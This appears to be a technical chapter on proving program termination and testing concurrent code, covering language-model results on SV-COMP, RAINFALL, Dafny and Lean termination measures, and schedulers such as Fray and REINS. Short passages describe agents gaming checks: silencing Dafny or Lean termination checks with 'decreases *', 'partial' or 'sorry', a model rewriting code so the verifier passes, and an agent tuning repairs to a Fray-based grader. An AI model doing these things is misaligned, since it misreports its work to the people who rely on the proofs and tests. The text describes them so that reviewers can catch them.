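A failed search for a ranking function doesn't show that a loop runs forever. That takes a proof of its own. Suppose an agent forgets the line `y = y + 1`:

```python
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
```

If x is positive and y is 0 or less, x never gets smaller and the loop never ends. Provers usually show this with a recurrent set, a set of states from which the loop can always run another round and return to the set. Here the set contains all states with x > 0 and y ≤ 0. One round leaves y unchanged and replaces x with x − y, which is at least x, so the new state is also in the set. To show that the program can run forever, a prover needs only to check this property and show that some run reaches the set. It can search for the set with templates, much as it does for ranking functions.

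A tool can also output a witness, which is a version of its result that another tool can check. For non-termination, the witness is a small graph that must contain a cycle. Its nodes stand for program states, and its edges are labelled with lines of code. A separate tool, the validator, then checks that the program can follow the path into the cycle and repeat it forever. The witness doesn't need to give the exact inputs.

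### Language models on contest programs

SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, compares such tools on the same programs. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, describe the 15th contest, in which each run of a verifier could use 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. Sultan and colleagues took the 2,328 termination tasks of the 2025 contest, about two thirds of which always halt, and gave them to five language models. They scored the answers by the contest's rules:

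| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "may run forever", with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Unknown", or correct "may run forever" with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Wrong "may run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

One wrong "terminates" cancels the points from 16 correct ones, so a system should give that answer only if it is more than 94% (32/34) likely to be right, and otherwise answer "unknown". Sultan and colleagues tested the models in two settings. In the first, each model gave one answer per task, and the choice of when to answer "unknown" was left to the model. In the second, they took ten answers per task, ignored those without a verdict, and counted a verdict only if the rest all agreed. If they disagreed, the result was "unknown".

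| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers in agreement | Correct "may run forever" verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

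The maximum score was 4,079. PROTON, from Tata Consultancy Services, won the termination category, and with the ten-answer rule GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The rule helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B gained almost 2,700 points because many of its wrong answers turned into "unknown", which loses no points. The comparison doesn't account for computing resources, since the tools ran on ordinary processors and the models needed many samples per task.

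Neither models nor tools have to prove termination to earn these scores. A correct "terminates" verdict earns two points without any argument, so a model that recognises what halting code usually looks like gets full marks for it. Beyer and Strejček explain that tools in the 2026 contest could attach a witness to a "terminates" verdict, but that the result of checking it didn't affect the score. Sultan and colleagues write that PROTON uses a bounded model checker to find runs that never end, and falls back on high-confidence checks from another tool for its "terminates" verdicts. Provers that do construct proofs can also get them wrong. Frohn's slides on a separate termination contest, *termCOMP ’26* (2026), list a faulty termination proof by AProVE.

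The contest does require evidence for a "may run forever" answer, and the models fell well short of this requirement. GPT-5 usually recognised a program that could run forever, but the validator accepted its witness in only 41% of those cases. In the rest, the witness graph was correctly formatted, but the validator rejected the path it described. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, whereas the contest accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the figure under contest rules may be somewhat higher.

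Program length seems to be part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs, 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's witnesses were correct at the first attempt, about twice its rate on the whole set. Scores also fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly predicted would terminate averaged 13,492 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 4,422 for its correct predictions of termination. Longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated loops, so length itself may not be the cause.

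GPT-5's error rate varied widely by type of program. It made almost no errors on plain loops, arrays and recursion, and failed on 1.3% of the largest group, programs generated from software product lines. It failed on 15% of multi-threaded programs, mostly by reporting that a terminating program could run forever. It also failed on 5.9% of a small set of programs with linked lists, and on all of a smaller set derived from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A job queue is multi-threaded, so the near-perfect results on simple loops are a poor guide to how well a model would judge one.

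Sultan and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have memorised the tasks and their answers, although both are public. Renaming functions and variables in a related set of programs didn't lower the results, and the models also did well when asked for evidence in a format that had not appeared online.

That format is a divergence precondition, a formula that says which inputs make the program run forever. For the loop without `y = y + 1`, it is "x > 0 and y ≤ 0". A formula is sound if every input that satisfies it makes the program run forever, and complete if it covers every input that does so. Sultan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was both, and used the theorem prover Z3 to compare it with a human-written formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% right at the first attempt on 40 short programs with linear conditions, and about 77% on 40 with products and squares. Its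 mistakes on the harder set were mainly formulas that did not account for a check before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

A formula that covers only some of the bad inputs still describes a real bug, so the strict marking understates how useful these answers are to a programmer. A formula is also easier to act on than a graph. A developer who learns that the loop hangs for "x > 0 and y ≤ 0" can reject those inputs or notice that a line is missing. However, the programs had at most two inputs and no threads or complicated data in memory.

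### A model proposes and a verifier checks

A model's verdict is hard to trust without evidence, but a ranking function is evidence that a tool can check. Li and colleagues built RAINFALL around this idea. It marks four slots in a C program, and the language model may write only in those: before the loop, at the start of the loop body, at the end of the body, and just after that for assertions. This is the x and y loop with the slots filled correctly:

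```c
int old1, new1 = -y;                  // slot 1
int old2, new2 = x;
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1; old2 = new2;         // slot 2
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y; new2 = x;              // slot 3
    assert((old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||           // slot 4
           (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 &&
            old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2));
    assert(new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0));
}
```

The variables `old1` and `old2` store the two components of the ranking function before a round, and `new1` and `new2` store them afterwards. The first assertion checks that one component is active and falls. The second requires the loop to stop once the last component is negative. If both assertions hold in every round for every input, the loop always halts.

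This means the verifier has to check a safety property ("these assertions never fail") instead of a liveness property ("the loop halts"). RAINFALL runs three checks on the model's answer.

The first check removes what the model added, compares the result with the original program, and confirms that the additions don't change any of the program's own variables. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model replaces `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. The variable x is then a valid ranking function, but for a different program. Without this check, the verifier would report success.

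The second check makes sure that the assertions are complete. If a model left out the condition `old2 > new2`, for instance, the remaining assertions would hold even for some loops that never end.

Finally, UAutomizer tries to prove the assertions for all inputs. Suppose the model had proposed (−y, x − 2). If x and y both start at 1, each component is −1 at the start of the round, so neither can be active and the first assertion fails. RAINFALL returns this counterexample to the model, which can then correct x − 2 to x. In a test on 170 programs, the three checks reported 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively.

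An agent can get some of the benefit without a verifier by leaving the assertions in the code and running its ordinary tests. If it has forgotten `y = y + 1` and a test starts with y at −3, the first assertion fails in the first round because −y hasn't fallen. The agent then gets a line number and two values instead of just a timeout. In the correct loop with y at −1,000,000,000, the assertions keep holding, and the value of −y shows roughly how far the loop still has to go. Any infinite run eventually fails an assertion, though this may take more rounds than the sandbox allows.

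Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on two collections with 358 programs in total, some of which appear in both. All come from SV-COMP and all halt. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and at most six queries per program, RAINFALL proved termination for 333, or 93%. It proved 302 on the first query and 321 by the second.

| Tool | Programs proved, of 358 |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL with PROTON 2.1 | 346 |
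| RAINFALL | 333 |
| RAINFALL without the slots | 326 |
| LOOPY | 314 |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |
| FreqTerm | 155 |
| PROTON's language model alone | 15 |

LOOPY also uses a language model to suggest ranking functions, but it doesn't pass the verifier's feedback back to the model. The version of RAINFALL without the slots prompts the model for a ranking function as a formula and turns it into assertions itself. Its result was within seven programs of the full system's, so most of the advantage over the older tools comes from combining a capable model with a verifier and feedback. PROTON 2.1 contains a small model that its makers trained for this task, but that model contributed nothing here because PROTON could prove the 15 programs without it.

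RAINFALL often failed because the verifier ran out of time. It failed on nine programs in one of the collections. In five of them, the loops used remainders or multiplied variables, and UAutomizer couldn't check the proposed function within 60 seconds. With ten minutes, it confirmed three of the five. The symbolic tools were faster when they succeeded. UAutomizer averaged about 8 seconds for a program it could prove, and RAINFALL about 57.

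The results cover only programs that have a single `while` loop and halt. They therefore don't show what RAINFALL would do with a loop that runs forever, though its checks should prevent it from reporting that such a loop terminates. Its only other output is "unknown", so it can't identify a loop as non-terminating.

The termination arguments also don't account for overflow. A C int usually has 32 bits, so it can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If x starts at 5 and y at −1,000,000,000, x passes that limit in the third round. The C standard doesn't define what happens next, so the proof for unbounded integers doesn't apply. For C code, a developer would also need to prove that no overflow occurs, or restrict the inputs.

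### Languages that demand a termination measure

Some programming languages make termination proofs part of ordinary work. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, requires a measure for every loop and every recursive function. It can often guess one. For the x and y loop the natural guess is x itself, which doesn't always fall, so the programmer has to supply something better:

```dafny
method Run(a: int, b: int) {
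  var x, y := a, b;
  while x > 0
    decreases (if y <= 0 then 1 - y else 0), x
  {
    x, y := x - y, y + 1;
  }
}
```

The `decreases` line contains the lexicographic ranking function from above. Dafny passes the proof to an automatic solver and rejects the method if the solver can't complete it. Dafny's integers are unbounded, so they can't overflow.

Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, automatically accepts a recursive function if each recursive call works on a smaller part of its argument, such as the tail of a list. For other functions, the programmer names a measure after the keyword `termination_by`, and Lean must find or be given a proof that the measure decreases at every recursive call. Without this requirement, Lean could accept a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, and someone could subtract f(n) from both sides to prove that 0 equals 1, which would make Lean's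 logic inconsistent.

An agent that writes in these languages gets much better feedback than a timeout. Before the program runs, the error message points to the loop or call whose measure might not fall, and an accepted program is proven to terminate on every input. In return, the agent must find the measure and often also state invariants that the proof relies on, such as "y never decreases".

An agent trying to clear a termination error might also bypass the check instead of proving that the program terminates. In Dafny, `decreases *` permits a loop to run forever. In Lean, `partial` switches off the termination check for a function, and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. Whoever relies on the result should therefore search the code for these.

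Such an exemption is sometimes right. The worker threads in the job queue are supposed to run for as long as the service does, and a proof that they halt would reveal a bug. A sensible design exempts the outer loop, which waits for the next job, and requires a termination measure for the code that handles each job. Even then, the proof doesn't usefully limit how long a job can take. Dafny accepts the x and y loop, which runs for billions of iterations on some inputs.

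### From contest programs to repositories

Results from the 2026 contest give some idea of what happens on larger code. In the main termination category, Beyer and Strejček report that PROTON solved 1,780 of 2,146 tasks and wrongly reported an infinite run once. In another 162 tasks its verdict was right, but no validator confirmed the witness it needed. UAutomizer solved 1,558 tasks and AProVE 1,011, both without a wrong answer. The contest also included termination tasks from two real projects, the Linux device drivers and uthash, a hash-table library for C. SV-COMP (2026) publishes the scores separately:

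| | Main category | Linux drivers | uthash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 2,146 | 215 | 32 |
| Maximum score | 3,734 | 257 | 64 |
| PROTON | 3,368 | 37 | 54 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 201 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,152 | 125 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 1,427 | 87 | 50 |

PROTON, which won the main category easily, got only 14% of the available points on the drivers. UAutomizer did best there and scored nothing on uthash. The two sets differ in more than their code, since most driver tasks can run forever and all the uthash tasks halt. Still, a high rank in the main category does little to predict how a tool will do on a particular project, and a team would have to try several tools on its own code.

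Even the driver tasks are easier than a repository in one respect, because each is a self-contained program. Contest programs get their input from a function that returns an arbitrary number. A real service might read from a network connection until the client closes it, so whether the loop halts depends on the client. The read itself may also never return. A prover can handle this only by making an assumption, for example that every read times out after 30 seconds, and the proof doesn't hold if the assumption is false.

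Calls to outside code raise a similar problem. If the document converter in the job queue uses a font library whose source isn't available, somebody has to promise that each call to it returns.

Data structures in memory make the ranking function harder to find. The converter can avoid following a circular reference forever by recording the objects it has visited and skipping them. The ranking function is then the number of objects not yet visited. To check it, a prover must analyze the whole program, not just the loop, and establish that the document has finitely many objects and that neither the converter nor any other thread adds new ones during the conversion.

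Some researchers look only for runs that never end, instead of trying to prove that whole repositories terminate. Sultan and colleagues cite Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024), who searched millions of lines of code for such runs. Their method uses recurrent sets and infers what each function needs from memory, so it can analyse functions one at a time. It deliberately examines only some of the possible runs. This is enough to show that a bug is real, but if the search finds nothing, the code may still contain an infinite loop.

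Evidence for each alarm matters more in a repository than in a contest. About a third of the programs that Sultan and colleagues used can run forever, far more than one would expect in working software. Suppose one function in 1,000 can hang, and a language model recognises it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The developer then gets about ten false alarms for every real bug. A validator that checks a witness for each alarm could remove the false alarms, but with the witnesses GPT-5 produced in early 2026, it would also have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

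## Experiments on concurrent code

A multi-threaded program has to be correct on every input and under every interleaving of its threads' steps, and the number of interleavings grows very fast. Two threads of 10 steps each have 184,756 interleavings. Each thread's steps stay in order, so this is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 positions go to the first thread. Adding a third thread of 10 steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

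Many of these interleavings give the same result, because swapping two steps that touch different data has no effect. Failing interleavings can still be a large share. In the job queue, two workers each look at the first job and then remove it. Their steps can interleave in six ways, and in four of those both workers look before either removes anything. If all six were equally likely, two-thirds of runs would fail.

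The agent's test passed because the possible interleavings, or orders in which the threads' steps can run, are far from equally likely. Looking and removing take a tiny fraction of a second, while an operating system often lets a thread run for thousands of times as long before switching to another. The same test on the same idle machine also tends to repeat similar timing, so a thousand reruns may cover only a few interleavings. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fray* that rerunning tests is still the usual way to look for concurrency bugs in Java projects. Researchers have begun to try better methods on code written by language models.

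### Race detection

Suppose each worker thread adds one to a shared counter, `finished`, after every job. Adding one means reading the old value and writing a new one. If two workers both read 41 and both write 42, the counter misses a job. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes.

A race detector looks for such pairs with the happens-before order, which links the steps of a run by a few rules:

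- The steps of a single thread follow the order of its code.
- When a thread releases a lock, that step comes before the next time any thread takes the same lock.
- Starting a thread comes before everything the thread does, and all of that comes before the moment when another thread has finished waiting for it to end.

The rules chain together. If no chain leads from one access to another in either direction, nothing in the program's synchronisation fixes their order.

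To follow the chains, a detector can keep a row of counters for each thread, showing how far into every other thread's work a chain reaches. When worker A releases a lock, the detector stores A's counters with the lock. When worker B takes the lock, the detector raises B's counters to the stored values wherever those are higher. Suppose A wrote `finished` at its step 7, and B writes it while B's counter for A is still at 4. No chain connects the two writes, so the detector reports a race even if the writes were a second apart and the final count was right, and the test needs no assertion about `finished`.

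The detector still depends on what happened in the run. Suppose A wrote `finished`, then took and released a lock for an unrelated purpose, and B took that lock before its own write. A chain then connects the two writes by accident, so the detector misses the race. In another run B might go first, and there would be no chain. Predictive analysis, which *Dynamic Race Detection With O(1) Samples* (2025) reviews, tries to find such races without running the program again, by working out which other orders of the recorded steps were possible.

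A program can also be free of data races and still be wrong. If a worker takes a lock to look at the first job, releases it, and takes it again to remove the job, every access is synchronised, and two workers can still run job 17. This is an atomicity violation: another thread got in between two steps that belong together. The opposite case is common too. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, cite studies in which most data races were harmless. (The C and C++ standards, however, assign no meaning at all to a program with a data race.)

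### Controlled scheduling

A tester can control which thread runs next instead of waiting for the operating system to produce a bad interleaving. Fray does this for Java programs in four steps.

1. It inserts an extra lock in front of every operation by which threads coordinate, such as taking an ordinary lock or waiting for a signal.
2. Its own scheduler holds all the extra locks, so each thread stops when it reaches one.
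3. The scheduler picks a thread that can make progress and releases its lock. That thread runs alone until it reaches the next extra lock.
4. If an assertion fails, an exception escapes or no thread can continue, Fray saves the sequence of choices, and a developer can replay the failure.

Fray switches threads only at these points, which limits the number of schedules. In a program without data races this loses nothing, because what two threads do between these points can't affect each other. Li, Kang and colleagues prove that every failure Fray finds can occur in the original program. They also prove that if a program has no data races and doesn't depend on timers, random numbers or outside input, every concurrency bug in it shows up in some schedule Fray can produce, though a given search may not try that schedule.

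Fray was run on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects: the message-streaming system Apache Kafka, the search library Lucene, and Google's Guava library. By running these tests and their assertions under new schedules, it found 18 bugs that can make 371 of the tests fail. Intermittent failures are very hard to debug, and Elastic's *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* describes how Fray turned one into a failure that developers could reproduce at will.

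There are too many schedules to try them all, so a scheduler needs a strategy for choosing among them. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) notes that random strategies tend to beat systematic ones on large programs, and that Amazon and Microsoft have used random strategies. The simplest one, picking a thread at random at every step, rarely runs one thread far ahead of the other. If a program has two threads and a bug appears only when the first completes 20 steps before the second starts, this strategy produces that order about once in a million runs.

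Probabilistic concurrency testing does much better on such bugs. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the ready thread with the highest priority. It also picks a few random steps in advance and drops the running thread to the lowest priority when the run reaches one of them. In the 20-step example, the right thread gets the higher priority, and so runs first, half the time.

The number of priority drops depends on the depth of the bug the tester is looking for. Depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints that a schedule must meet to trigger the bug. "The job starts before the database connection is open" has depth 1. The queue's collision has depth 2, because A must look before B removes and B must look before A removes. To find bugs of depth $d$, the scheduler uses $d-1$ drops. Musuvathi, Burckhardt and Kothari (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic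 Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, show that for a program with $n$ threads and $k$ steps, each run finds such a bug with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{n\,k^{d-1}}.$$

The job queue shows where the formula comes from. The scheduler triggers the collision if worker A starts with the highest priority, which has probability $1/n$, and the single priority drop falls between A reading the job and removing it, which has probability $1/k$. Worker B then runs and takes the same job, which is still in the queue. With two threads and 1,000 steps, the chance is at least 1 in 2,000 per run, so about 6,000 runs, which take a minute at 100 runs a second, give a 95% chance of finding the bug.

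The 3/N rule for clean runs limits only how often the program fails under the tester's scheduler. Here 6,000 clean runs support a stronger conclusion, since any depth-2 bug that this test input can trigger would probably have appeared. But the number of runs needed grows quickly with depth, and for a depth-3 bug in the same program the guarantee requires about six million.

The method therefore relies on most bugs being shallow. Musuvathi and colleagues hypothesized this, and Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic (2016) report in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* that many bugs in practice are shallow. They look for a fixed set of schedules that contains every permitted ordering of any $d$ events, so that testing would not depend on chance. Finding the smallest such set is hard in general, but they construct small ones for programs whose events form a tree.

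### Bounded model checking of threads

A model checker systematically explores the orders in which threads can run. At each point where several threads could run next, it saves the program's state, picks one thread and continues. When the run ends, it returns to the last saved state with an untried choice and takes that choice. If it reaches a state it has already explored, it abandons that path.

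Recognising states that have already been visited can save a lot of work. If the two threads of 10 steps from the earlier example don't affect each other, the state depends only on how many steps each thread has completed, from 0 to 10. That gives 11 × 11 = 121 states, and all 184,756 interleavings are paths through them. But ten such threads have about 26 billion states, and threads that share data produce more, because the order of their steps changes the values in memory.

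In practice, the checker therefore needs bounds on the number of threads, the number of loop rounds and the length of each run. Completing the search without finding an error proves that there is none within those bounds for the given input and the properties checked. No number of random schedules can prove that. However, the checker is slower and can handle fewer programs. Java PathFinder, a well-known model checker, executes Java programs in its own simulated machine and needs a hand-written substitute for each library function that isn't written in Java. Li, Kang and colleagues compared it with Fray on 53 programs with known bugs. When both tools chose threads at random, Fray found 70% more of the bugs.

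### When the tool is also the judge

An agent can use a controlled scheduler while it repairs a bug, and a grader can use the same scheduler to decide whether the repair works.

Suppose an agent has to repair a work-stealing queue, in which the owner takes jobs from one end while idle threads steal from the other. The two ends are usually far apart, but the owner and a thief can conflict when both try to take the last job. The agent changes one character of the code, runs the test repeatedly, sees it pass every time and submits the repair. Ordinary reruns rarely make both threads try to take the last job at the same time, so Fray might still find a failure after a few thousand schedules.

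With access to Fray, the agent could have found that failure itself. But if Fray is also used for the final evaluation, the agent can test its repair with Fray before submitting it, so a better score may partly come from knowing what Fray checks. Rejections would still be reliable, because every failure that Fray reports can really happen, but accepted repairs are less certain. A faulty repair can pass because the search never reached the schedule that exposes the fault, or because the test has no assertion for what the repair broke. Evaluating repairs with a different search strategy and a larger budget, or reviewing them by hand, would provide a more independent check.

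### CONCUR

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing concurrent programs from scratch and checks the programs with Java PathFinder. Its 115 problems are 43 from a standard textbook on Java concurrency and 72 reworded variants. The problem descriptions limit the number of threads and loop iterations to keep the checking feasible. For each problem, PathFinder follows runs up to ten times as deep as the deepest run of a reference solution, within a time limit. A program counts as correct only if it compiles and PathFinder reports no error.

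| Model | Accepted at first try | At least one of three accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.39% | 91.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.83% | 79.13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.09% | 73.91% |
| GPT-4o | 60.00% | 82.61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.57% | 61.74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.09% | 65.22% |

All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, and most of the other 17 are small or older still, so the scores say little about what current models can do. The reasons for rejection are more informative. The 23 models wrote 2,645 programs at the first try, and the benchmark rejected 1,816:

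| Reason for rejection | Programs |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | 1,279 |
| Uncaught exception | 214 |
| Checker crashed or ran out of resources | 81 |
| Race | 77 |
| No main method to start from | 74 |
| Deadlock | 68 |
| Only one thread | 23 |
| Starvation | 0 |

(The figures for individual models add up to fewer races and deadlocks, 71 and 47, but the totals shown here match the number of rejected programs exactly.)

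A compiler alone would reject 70% of these programs, so most would have failed without a model checker. Races and deadlocks account for 145 programs, or 8%. Huang and colleagues don't report how many rejected programs pass an ordinary run, which would be the most useful figure. Some of the exceptions probably occur only under particular interleavings, while others occur every time.

A deadlock can be easy to find. In the one example that Huang and colleagues print, two worker threads are waiting to take a job from an empty queue, apparently because the program never shut them down. PathFinder had explored 26 states at a depth of 26, which suggests that it found the deadlock on the first path it tried. An ordinary run would probably have hung too, and a time limit would have caught it. In a service, the same state would be normal, since idle workers are supposed to wait for the next job.

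CONCUR found no starvation, but its check can miss real cases and flag false ones. A thread starves if it waits forever while others keep getting their turn. The check flags a thread that is never scheduled between its creation and its end, so it would miss one that runs once and then waits forever for a lock. Conversely, a thread that hasn't run when the checker reaches its bound might run at the next step. Starvation is a liveness property, which the check approximates over finite executions, and whether a thread starves also depends on how fairly the scheduler is assumed to treat threads. Huang and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small for starvation to arise.

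They also reviewed 115 of the 829 accepted programs by hand and agreed with the acceptance of 106 (92%). Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads too early, two had no real interaction between their threads, and one had incomplete classes. In one program, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share, so there was no race or deadlock for PathFinder to find. Exploring more interleavings wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because no assertion required the threads to share the object.

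The review covered only accepted programs, so it can't show how many correct programs the benchmark rejected, for example among the 81 on which the checker stopped without a conclusive result.

DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, still in development in July 2026, addresses the missing assertions by giving each of its nearly 200 real bugs its own oracle. It separates finding, reproducing and repairing a bug, and its programs are in Go, Rust, C and C++.

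### Tests that make threads meet

A scheduler can only reorder the threads that a test starts. If the test calls a library from one thread, or gives each thread its own data, no schedule will expose a bug in how threads share data. *ConCovUp* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of agents to write tests meant to expose such bugs. Static analysis first lists pairs of places in the code that access the same shared variable, where at least one of the two writes to it. One agent then works backwards from each place to find inputs that lead there, and another writes a test with two threads. The system runs the test, records which pairs it reached and tries again for the rest, up to three rounds.

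On nine C and C++ libraries, ordinary Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36.6% of the pairs on average, while ConCovUp reached 68.1% with the same model. With the list of pairs alone, the figure was only 39.2%, so most of the gain came from working out how to reach the pairs and from the feedback. Results also varied by model, with 55.9% for GPT 5.4 and 28.1% for Kimi K2.5.

The tests that failed often had a familiar fault. For the compression library zlib, the agents kept giving each thread its own data stream, even after correctly noting that the threads needed to share one. A pair counts as reached if two threads access the same memory at any time during the run, even if the accesses are far apart in time. The race detector ThreadSanitizer issued 19 warnings on the generated tests. These are leads for a developer to check, and Cai and colleagues don't present them as confirmed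 bugs.

### An agent that plans the schedule

Random schedulers don't use any information about what the code is for. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, have an agent read the program, guess where threads might interfere and write a plan for the scheduler. A plan lists a few events in the order they should occur, sometimes with a value that a variable must have at that point. The scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and makes all other choices at random. If nothing fails, the agent revises its guess based on whether the planned order occurred.

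One of the bugs it found is in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a flag that shows whether the list contains anything. When the flag is false, the engine skips a check on memory accesses.

1. The main thread removes the last block, notes that none are left and releases the lock on the list.
2. Before it updates the flag, a worker adds a new block and sets the flag to true.
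3. The main thread sets the flag to false.
4. The worker makes an invalid memory access. The engine skips the check and crashes.

The agent's first plan required only that step 2 come before step 3. The scheduler produced this order every time, but there was no crash because the worker's next registration of a block corrected the flag before anything read it. The second plan produced the crash by also requiring the worker to be in the middle of its memory accesses when the flag changed, and to make another access immediately afterwards.

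Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with other schedulers on 75 programs that contain 1,500 artificial bugs, with five hours for each program:

| Method | Bugs found, of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| REINS | 769 |
| SURW, which spreads its samples evenly over the orderings of selected events | 731 |
| RFF, which adapts fuzzing to schedules | 645 |
| Probabilistic concurrency testing, depth 10 | 489 |
| Random choice at every step | 439 |
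| Probabilistic concurrency testing, depth 3 | 413 |

REINS leads SURW by only 38 bugs, and each method ran once. The 75 programs are variants of 15 originals. REINS was the sole leader on six of the originals and SURW on another six, so the overall order could easily change in a second trial. REINS was weak where a bug required a variable to reach an unusual value through many small collisions, which a fast random scheduler can produce by running many schedules. The depth 3 result also shows that a method with a guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily the best in practice.

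No method found much more than half the bugs. One reason is that each program ran on a single input, and some of the bugs appear only with particular data as well as a particular schedule.

The clearest evidence for the agent's contribution comes from five variants of one video encoder, with 100 bugs in total. Random choice found 30 bugs, and REINS found 68, including all of those 30. An agent with the scheduler but not the rest of REINS found 46. REINS found only 41 when it read the code without first observing which variables the threads shared in real runs, because it lacked the execution feedback that helped it decide where to look.

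REINS also found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed the three in SpiderMonkey. It is far slower than random scheduling. On small programs it usually needed fewer than 100 schedules, but its median time to the first failure was about seven minutes, hundreds of times that of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest using random scheduling first to find the easy bugs. REINS recognises only crashes, failed assertions and hangs, so it would catch a queue silently losing a job only if an assertion checked for that.

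### A model checker in the repair loop

Li, Yi and colleagues put Java PathFinder inside an agent that repairs programs. PathFinder finds a failing interleaving, static analysis removes code unrelated to the failure, and the model receives the remaining code with the error report. PathFinder then checks the patch and returns any new error, for up to five attempts. With GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, the agent repaired 29 of 33 non-deadlock bugs but only 4 of 10 deadlocks.

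One of the four can be pictured as a job queue. A consumer locks the buffer, finds it empty and waits for an item. Waiting releases an inner lock but not the outer lock on the buffer, so the producer can never add an item. The model removed the outer lock from both operations. This was correct because the inner parts did their own locking, but in another program, removing a lock could create a race. A patch for a concurrency bug therefore needs to be checked for every kind of failure, not only the reported one.

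Over five rounds, the agent repaired 76% of the 43 programs on average, compared with 40% for SWE-agent, a general coding agent given the same model and error reports. The comparison somewhat favours the specialised agent, because Li, Yi and colleagues had left out programs whose bugs PathFinder couldn't detect. They also reviewed the final patches by hand and ran each repaired program 100 times with random scheduling, though 100 clean runs alone would be weak evidence that a repair was correct.

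### What these tools leave out

Most of these schedulers and checkers assume that a run is some interleaving of the threads' steps, but real processors don't always behave that way. Suppose x and y start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while the other sets y to 1 and then reads x. In every interleaving, the thread that reads last gets a 1. On common processors, both threads can read 0, because each write may wait in a buffer before the other thread can see it.

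If x and y are ordinary variables, a race detector will report a data race on them. But C and C++ also have "relaxed" atomic operations, which don't count as data races but still allow this outcome. A race detector reports nothing for these, and a scheduler that only interleaves steps never produces the result. The guarantee of probabilistic concurrency testing doesn't carry over either, because it defines depth in terms of interleavings. Researchers have developed versions for these weak memory models, but a tester has to choose one deliberately.

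Distributed systems can also fail in ways that thread scheduling alone cannot cause. Fray controls the threads of one Java process, but Kafka normally runs on many machines, where messages can arrive late or twice and a server can crash between two writes that belong together. A test covers such events only if someone simulates them.

Finally, a bound on the number of threads or jobs can hide a bug completely. Suppose a queue has four workers, and some jobs submit a smaller job and wait for its result. With three such jobs, one worker is always free to run the smaller ones. With four at once, the workers can all end up waiting for smaller jobs that no worker is free to run. A model checker that explores every interleaving of three such jobs will correctly report no deadlock.

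## Liveness, model checking and proof

The document converter should halt on every input, but the service around it is meant to run for years. The same is true of schedulers, cluster controllers, and consensus protocols, which let several machines agree on one record of events. Users need these programs to keep making progress. For the job queue, this means every submitted job eventually runs, which is a liveness property that no finite run can refute.

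### Fairness

Taken literally, no job queue meets this requirement. The operating system chooses which thread runs next, and the queue's code can't stop it from ignoring the workers forever while users keep submitting jobs. Real schedulers don't behave like that, so a useful analysis excludes such runs with a fairness assumption. Two kinds are common:

- Weak fairness: an action that stays possible from some point on eventually happens.
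- Strong fairness: an action that becomes possible again and again eventually happens, even if it is impossible in between.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters for locks. If a worker waits for a lock that other workers keep taking and releasing, the lock is repeatedly free but never stays free. Weak fairness allows the worker to wait forever, but strong fairness doesn't. Many ordinary locks don't guarantee which worker gets them next, so a proof that assumes strong fairness may not apply to a program that uses them.

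A fairness assumption still leaves faults in the queue's design visible. If the workers always take the newest job and new jobs keep arriving, the oldest job may wait forever even though every worker gets its turns.

### The requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\Box P$ ("always P") means that P holds now and at every later moment. $\Diamond P$ ("eventually P") means that P holds now or at some later moment. The requirement on the queue is

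$$\forall j:\ \Box\bigl(\mathit{waiting}(j) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{runs}(j)\bigr)$$

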